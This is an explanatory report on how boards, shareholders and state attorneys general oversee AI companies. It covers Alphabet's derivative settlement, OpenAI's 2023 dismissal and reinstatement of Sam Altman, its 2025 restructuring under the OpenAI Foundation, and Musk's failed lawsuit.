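The lawsuit succeeded where shareholder votes had failed partly because the founders' ten-vote shares gave them no advantage in court. It also produced a binding agreement that Lin's court can still enforce, whereas Alphabet could have ignored a shareholder proposal even if it had passed. A derivative suit therefore gives investors in a founder-controlled company much more power than a proposal does to change what the board must consider.

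A lawsuit of this kind is also much harder to use. The case took more than four years, and the funds relied on evidence from government and private antitrust cases, including over 1.1 million pages that Google had given to the Texas attorney general. By the time of the hearing, Google had lost three of those cases. Shareholders worried about a dangerous AI model would have comparable evidence only if the company had probably broken a law and someone had already investigated it. Such a lawsuit also usually comes after the damage, which is a serious drawback if the damage could be catastrophic.

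AI came up in the settlement mainly as a competition issue. Scott+Scott warned that Alphabet might use its market power to favor its own AI products, and cited evidence that Alphabet was already requiring the use of its AI tools for access to some distribution channels. Feldman said that within two years most of the $500 million could go toward complying with European AI regulation. Neither side asked the court to consider whether the AI models were safe.

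Coughlin also thought technology companies might have avoided such committees because they worried about making a group of directors responsible for receiving warnings. He was an opposing lawyer and was speculating, but the incentive is real. After *Marchand*, directors risk liability if they have no reporting system, but a committee that receives a clear warning and does nothing leaves a written record of its failure. A broad charter that does not name AI makes it easier to argue later that a particular warning was someone else's responsibility.

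### Named mandates at other companies

SHARE reports that Meta, Microsoft, Accenture, eBay, Cisco and Comcast have all assigned AI oversight to a board committee. This shows that a named mandate is practical for a large technology company. It also weakens Alphabet's argument that AI touches too many areas for one committee to handle, especially since AI is central to Microsoft's business too.

Meta is also an exception to Coughlin's claim at the hearing that no other large technology company had a comparable compliance committee. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, required Facebook (now Meta) to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Legal pressure led to the committees at both Meta and Alphabet, even though Mark Zuckerberg had voting control of Meta and Page and Brin had voting control of Alphabet.

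SHARE did not cite any AI product that one of these committees had delayed, changed or canceled. It argued for clear responsibility and earlier warnings, which are worthwhile even if they rarely change a decision.

In February 2025, while the charter of Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee still named human rights, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The charter gave the committee a clear reason to review that decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee debated it and agreed with management, raised objections that management overruled, or never discussed it. The charter made the committee responsible for overseeing the risk but gave it no veto over the policy. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can delay the release of a model.

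## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Until 2025, the directors who controlled OpenAI did not answer to shareholders, unlike Alphabet's directors, whose shareholders include two founders with most of the votes. A majority of OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time, and four of them dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Within five days he had his job back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

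### A nonprofit in charge of a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. To raise the money, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019).

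Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Later investments had lower caps. Microsoft's cap on the $10 billion it invested in 2023 started at six times that sum and rose by 20 percent a year, according to a court filing quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

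The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duties to the mission, not to investors. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The Fletcher School points out that Microsoft did not get a seat on the board.

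Formally, this structure removed the obstacle that shareholders face at Meta and Alphabet. Altman had no high-vote shares, and no investor could replace a director for putting safety ahead of profit.

By November 2023 the board had six members, according to Fan and Nguyen. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

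### What the board was not told

Most of the evidence about what these directors knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the nonprofit. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The court therefore did not rule on whether the directors' accounts were true. The witnesses testified under oath, but Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the fight over Altman and were recalling events from several years earlier.

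The best-supported complaint is that nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the entire board "voiced extreme concern" about this. Zilis has four children with Musk, which is a reason for caution, but McCauley gave the same account.

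Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project. ChatGPT used a model that had been available for more than eight months. This plausibly explains why managers did not think the release needed the board's attention, and it suggests carelessness or a different view of what mattered rather than concealment. Even so, the directors of a nonprofit with full legal control of the company learned about its most important product only after managers had released it.

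Safety approvals were a more direct problem. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Despite its name, it was separate from the board of directors, who needed someone to tell them what it had reviewed. McCauley testified that three incidents involving these reviews contributed to the dismissal, according to Heath:

- Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
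- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint review.
- He said OpenAI's legal department had concluded that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review, which McCauley considered a misrepresentation.

According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner also testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and that Altman told the board the model did not need one. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. When asked under oath whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

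These accounts of GPT-4 Turbo are less independent than they look. Sutskever also accused Altman of lying about the review, but he admitted in his deposition that his information came from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer involved and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her. The directors could have checked her account with a few phone calls before acting on it.

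David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, was asked to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and lied about it. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. If the assumption is correct, he was right, because directors who hear about skipped reviews only when something goes wrong cannot supervise releases that skip review without causing harm.

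### The startup fund and the fight over board seats

OpenAI had a startup fund that invested in other companies. Toner testified that D'Angelo heard questions about the fund's structure at a dinner and emailed the board to find out more. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. This concerned them partly because he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

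According to live coverage by Lopatto, Altman said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and that he never received any money from the fund. If so, he had little to gain from hiding it. But the rule barring conflicted directors from voting depended on directors disclosing their interests, and the others could not judge a conflict they didn't know about. Disclosure worked better when OpenAI considered buying power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both told the board about their interests and did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal was a strange bet on an unproven technology, and she could raise that objection because she knew the facts.

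The directors also disagreed about who should join the board. They had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with startup experience instead, which contributed to a deadlock. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because Quora sold access to competitors' AI models. Toner thought this was an excuse to remove a director who had become more active, since the board had already agreed that only companies training their own advanced models posed an unacceptable conflict.

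That October, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She later said on a podcast that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Altman had some reason to be upset about the paper, because federal regulators were investigating OpenAI when it was published. Sutskever, who soon voted to fire Altman, also thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper. At one point he supported removing Toner.

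### Five days in November

For at least a year, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal, but he thought it was hopeless while most directors were friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in 2023. Four of the six who remained could outvote Altman and Brockman, but if one of the four had changed sides, the vote would have been tied.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. The Marketing AI Institute quotes his testimony that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

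On Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him. The board also removed Brockman as a director. Its public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She quickly began trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

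Over the weekend, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would be willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were more open to it. Toner publicly disputed this. The talks ended almost immediately, reportedly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

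More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board had therefore lost the support of both the main source of its evidence and the director who compiled it.

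Microsoft made the threat credible by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. During the discussions, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. If Microsoft had paid, employees could have left without losing the value of their equity.

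Many employees also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. News outlets reported at the time that OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. These reports do not show how many employees signed for the money. Others may have admired him, distrusted a board that would not explain itself, or followed their colleagues.

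On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined. Sutskever said he had changed his mind because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed."

### Safety, trust or a badly run process

Some employees suspected that the directors had fired Altman for developing AI too quickly. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Lightcap and Shear denied that a safety dispute caused the firing.

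The new board's special committee, chaired by Taylor and Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the old board had accurately described its reasons in its statement and had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

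Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable." Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had considered both women's evidence, and that they themselves had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

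The safety and trust explanations overlap more than this argument suggests. Musk's lawyers asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had influenced the decision to dismiss Altman. Four concerned safety reviews or the failure to add a safety expert to the board. The directors could have been troubled by any of these without believing that a particular model was dangerous. They believed they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, which WilmerHale could accurately call a loss of trust. WilmerHale's finding is good evidence that the board was not trying to stop a dangerous product, but it does not show that the dispute was unrelated to safety oversight.

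OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the incidents. Zilis said this lack of public explanation worried her more than the removal of the directors. McCauley doubted that Taylor, who sat on the committee that commissioned the review, could be impartial about Altman, and recalled that Taylor had once mentioned their long acquaintance as a possible conflict. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, and the summary contains findings that favor the old board.

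Accounts of the process differ much less. WilmerHale found that the directors rushed and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry, or give Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named people who could confirm parts of the story, but he knew of no director who had spoken to them. Murati testified that she wanted Altman back partly because the board's process was not trustworthy or transparent. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

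The directors had a reason for secrecy. If they were right about Altman, warning him would have given him time to win over a colleague, and they needed every vote they had. But secrecy kept them from testing their evidence or preparing the people who would have to run OpenAI without him. They could have approached a successor, drafted a fuller explanation and briefed Microsoft an hour or two before the call without giving Altman much time to respond. It is impossible to know whether that would have been enough.

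### Why legal power was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the board could fire Altman, but it depended on him and his managers for the information it needed to decide when to do so. The directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, the fund from a dinner conversation, and much of Altman's alleged misconduct from screenshots. By the time they had enough evidence to act, it was in a form they were reluctant to show anyone.

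Better information alone would probably not have made the dismissal last. Murati knew more about the allegations than most of the directors, and she still wanted Altman back because she thought the company would fall apart without him. The board's decision bound OpenAI, but the board could not make employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them." Microsoft had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, apart from AGI, so it could have continued much of the work itself.

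The directors could have held out only if they preferred a ruined OpenAI to one led by Altman. Sutskever testified that when executives warned of the company's destruction, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply follows from the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity rather than preserve a company, though it sounds extreme. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER* quotes a similar remark that Brockman had once made: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it."

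Even someone who cares only about safety has a strong reply to Toner. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same kind of AI at an ordinary listed company, with no nonprofit above it. Microsoft's offer therefore made the board's most drastic option look bad for the mission as well as for investors, and a director could believe that Altman deserved dismissal and still vote to take him back.

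Zuckerberg's votes protect him from removal at Meta. Altman had no such votes and no equity in OpenAI, but he was nearly as hard to remove because the employees and investors the company needed would have followed him. A company whose charter denies investors a vote can still depend on their money.

### Changes to the board

When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors appointed after the dismissal lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

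OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines, created more board committees and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The conflict policy was a sensible response to the dispute over the startup fund, and the hotline lets employees report a skipped safety review without preparing a secret memo, but neither would prevent another mass resignation. The hotline's value also depends on who reads the reports and whether they reach the directors.

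The board has since grown and regained some of the expertise that Campbell found missing. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit's name since a restructuring in October 2025. They include Christiano, one of the safety researchers the old board had considered before it deadlocked, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board. Altman is also a director.

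## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024, thirteen months after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the authority to challenge the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Under the deal completed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can halt the release of a model, but it no longer runs the rest of the business.

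### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

Under the December plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder funding charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, objects that the company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. OpenAI had not promised that the new company would have the same mission.

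OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. In a statement before the deal closed, it said the change would let it raise the capital its mission required. Two of its executives made the same case at an OpenAI Forum event, where they discussed the computing power the company needed to build. OpenAI also wanted to attract and keep skilled employees.

The caps on investors' returns were part of the problem. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes Altman as arguing that the caps made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". An investor whose return OpenAI capped at six times the original stake could buy stock in a competitor with no cap.

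This is a good argument for removing the caps, but a weaker one for removing the nonprofit's control. The final deal ended the caps but let the nonprofit keep choosing the board, and investors still wanted the stock. The deal's terms imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, and by June 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because they expected it to use its powers sparingly.

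### How the plan changed

A company can usually restructure without a state's permission, but OpenAI's parent was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, after news of it emerged, and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze it. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in that state.

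The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for OpenAI's reversal in May 2025. Writing for OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) agreed that talks with the two offices had led to several changes.

OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Besides protecting the mission from investors, those rights would protect OpenAI's current directors from a bidder.

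The nonprofit's stake grew during the negotiations. In January 2025 it was reportedly going to receive about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation. When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had 26 percent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent.

### Shares that choose the directors

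The Foundation controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special shares called Class N. These give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these terms, and Delaware's statement of no objection contains very similar ones.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, merge, sell major assets, or create most kinds of new stock that carry a vote on directors, as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares. A hostile bidder could therefore buy most of OpenAI's ordinary stock without gaining the power to choose any directors.

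OpenAI's public description of the structure leaves out one limit on this control. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worries that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission ahead of profits.

Investors would find it difficult to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, then when the deal closed, shareholders who disagreed with the Foundation would have needed 90 percent of the stock it did not own. Without Microsoft, they would have had only 47 percent of the total, so Microsoft could have blocked any removal that the Foundation opposed. Even if investors succeeded, the Foundation would appoint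 the replacements.

A greater weakness is that the Foundation can give up its Class N shares, and with them its power to appoint directors. The memorandum leaves this decision to the Foundation's own board.

### A special duty for safety and security

On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a stricter duty than directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have.

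Suppose a test suggests that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $5 billion. The directors are not allowed to count the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model. If they were considering the delay because the model writes badly, they could weigh the cost as usual.

The stricter duty still leaves room for commercial arguments. A director could say that a delay would hurt the mission by letting a less careful competitor take the lead or by leaving OpenAI with less money for safety research. Either claim might be true, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether the director was motivated by the mission or the stock price.

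### A committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The SSC's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI must give California's attorney general copies of the contract and any important amendments, and give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. The public has seen neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

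The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees. The company must also give him everything it regularly gives its directors, along with any other information it gives them about safety and security. These rights would not have helped with the release of ChatGPT, because managers had not told the board about it.

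The Foundation can request the staff, research, models and other resources that it reasonably needs for its mission, and the company must provide them without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A determined board could use this term to get researchers and computing power for its own investigation of a model.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

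Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who did not when the deal closed, and the agreements with both states required a second such director by late October 2026.

OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about what was happening inside the company. Directors who approve the budget and question managers are better informed than those who only hear from the company occasionally.

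The Foundation directors who are supposed to supervise the company's board are mostly the same people who sit on it. If OpenAI Group released a model that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had told it to hold back, the Foundation could sue to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, but nearly everyone voting on this would have taken part in the decision to release the model. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who sits on both boards.

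The two states responded by requiring directors with both roles to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help a conscientious director remember whose interests to consider at a given meeting, but it does nothing about a director who cares mostly about the company. A second director who serves only the Foundation would be more useful, although two votes would still be a small minority.

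### What the nonprofit lost and kept

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with the December plan and the final deal. The table draws mainly on its comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control of its management | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
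| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors balance them, at best | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
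| State oversight | Over the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the terms of the deal |

The final deal was much better for the nonprofit than the December plan, but the nonprofit still lost a lot of the control it had under the old structure. Before October 2025, its directors could overrule the company on anything, including prices, lobbying and the choice of business partners. They can now replace company directors who make bad decisions on these subjects, but cannot make the decisions themselves.

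The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" but accepts that investors in a listed company might not have tolerated the old arrangement.

OpenAI's unusual promise to help a competitor survived the restructuring in a weaker form. Its Charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will follow. But the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

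It is harder to say whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially. Under the old caps, it would have received nearly everything if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable, but little if OpenAI had merely done well. It now owns ordinary stock that is already worth a great deal. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That would require growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the nonprofit would receive.

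Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The nonprofit does have an incentive to favor speed, but probably only a small part of it comes from the warrant. According to OpenAI, the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so a rushed release that raises the price for a year or two would not increase it. The 26 percent stake gives the Foundation a more immediate interest in growth, because it funds the Foundation's charitable work. The old right to profits above the caps also rewarded enormous commercial success.

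### Who decides what counts as safety

The mission-only duty and the SSC's approval right both depend on the phrase "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define, though it does include all of the SSC's actions and decisions in the phrase. Directors therefore have a strong reason to treat any subject the committee takes up as a safety issue. An assertive committee could use this to bring a disputed subject under the mission-only duty by acting on it.

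The difficulty comes earlier, when someone decides whether a question should go to the committee. A model that can design a virus is clearly a safety issue, but the classification is less clear if OpenAI wants to sell a model to the military, lobby against a safety law, show advertisements to teenagers or cut a research team's budget. Managers will usually be the first to classify such questions, and they may in good faith see them as ordinary business. Companies also used the ordinary business argument to keep AI proposals off shareholder ballots, but the SEC's staff used to review it.

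Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and to say whether its Safety and Security Committee had reviewed its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase.

The extent of the committee's power before a release is also unclear. Under the memorandum, the SSC can oversee model development as well as deployment and require measures to reduce risk, but the strongest measure named is halting a release. A model can cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. OpenAI could argue that the SSC may demand better safeguards at that stage but may not stop the work. The SSC could answer that "mitigation measures" is a broad term and that the memorandum does not limit them to releases. The unpublished documents may settle the question.

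### Who can enforce the terms

The two attorneys general are the main enforcers. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a significant weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. California's attorney general can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also requires advance notice of major governance changes.

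Bonta has a right to advance warning but not a veto. If the board decided to surrender the Foundation's Class N shares, he or his successor would have about three weeks to persuade it to stop or to ask a court to intervene. Disputes under the memorandum go to the state court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking its terms, and it stays in force unless both sides agree in writing to end it.

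The attorneys general can also sue Foundation directors who neglect their duties to the mission. In principle, they could sue if the directors refused to remove reckless members of the company's board, or if the SSC approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain suggests that the states may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit they oversee now has less power. Under the old structure, the attorneys general could intervene but had no regular schedule for doing so. California's office can now meet members of a Foundation board committee twice a year and senior company managers every quarter.

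Enforcement still depends on two elected officials who have many other responsibilities. To enforce the conditions, they also need to know what the company did. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require the SSC to record its reasons for approving a model. Not For Private Gain called on the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of important decisions. Without such records, an investigator who suspected that the committee had approved a release to please investors would have to rely mainly on its members' memories.

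Hardly anyone else can enforce the terms. The memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee who learns of a violation can report it but cannot sue under the agreement. The company's larger shareholders can sue its directors for failing to balance the interests that a public benefit corporation must consider, but most of these shareholders bought the stock to make money. The Foundation owns enough stock to bring such a case, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

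### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million in its early years, sued as a private citizen in August 2024 to enforce its original mission. To win, he had to show that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal obligation to use his money for a particular charitable purpose, and that they had broken it. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and accused Microsoft of helping them.

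Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* that Elon Musk wanted $150 billion for a charitable trust and a court order unwinding OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable-trust claim go to trial although she thought the evidence was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury never decided the merits of that claim. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

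Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when he should have known about the alleged breach. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that he dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. That investment had its own cap. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019.

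OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive rather than technical, because the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that there was no finding on the charitable trust. Savitt may have fairly described how OpenAI argued the case, but Molo was right about the trust, since the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. Neither the dismissal nor the agreements with the two states establish that the 2025 restructuring was lawful. The agreements record that the attorneys general would not object, and California's office reserved all its rights.

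A time limit on lawsuits can also protect an organization that changes in stages. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015, a nonprofit with a capped-profit company in 2019, and a foundation that owned about a quarter of a conventional company in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little evidence that profits would displace the mission, but waiting for that evidence risked missing the deadline.

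Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) suggests he had already appealed, but the article describes only his announcement. In mid-June, The Next Web (2026) was still reporting that his lawyers had said they would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would have a hard time, because the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably have to send the charitable-trust claim back for another trial.

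### What a stock market listing would change

The verdict removed one of the main obstacles to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately first, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

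Going public would not cancel OpenAI's agreements with the states. But the memorandum does not require the Foundation to keep its Class N shares when the company goes public, and bankers or large investors might ask the Foundation to give them up. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contract would both remain in place after a listing.

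The Fletcher School expects a listing to increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money for shareholders. A daily share price makes the financial cost of caution much easier to see. If the SSC halted a major release and the stock fell by 10 percent, a company worth $1.25 trillion would lose $125 billion in value, and employees with stock would know their own losses the same day. The certificate forbids directors to consider such losses when they decide a safety issue, but they would certainly hear about them.

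New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which at a valuation of $852 billion is about 23 percent, down from 26. Dilution makes it easier for other investors to remove a director, though it does not affect the Class N shares. If the Foundation and Microsoft together held less than a third of the votes, the remaining shareholders could remove a director even if both objected. At first they would need nearly all of the other votes, and many small investors never vote, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

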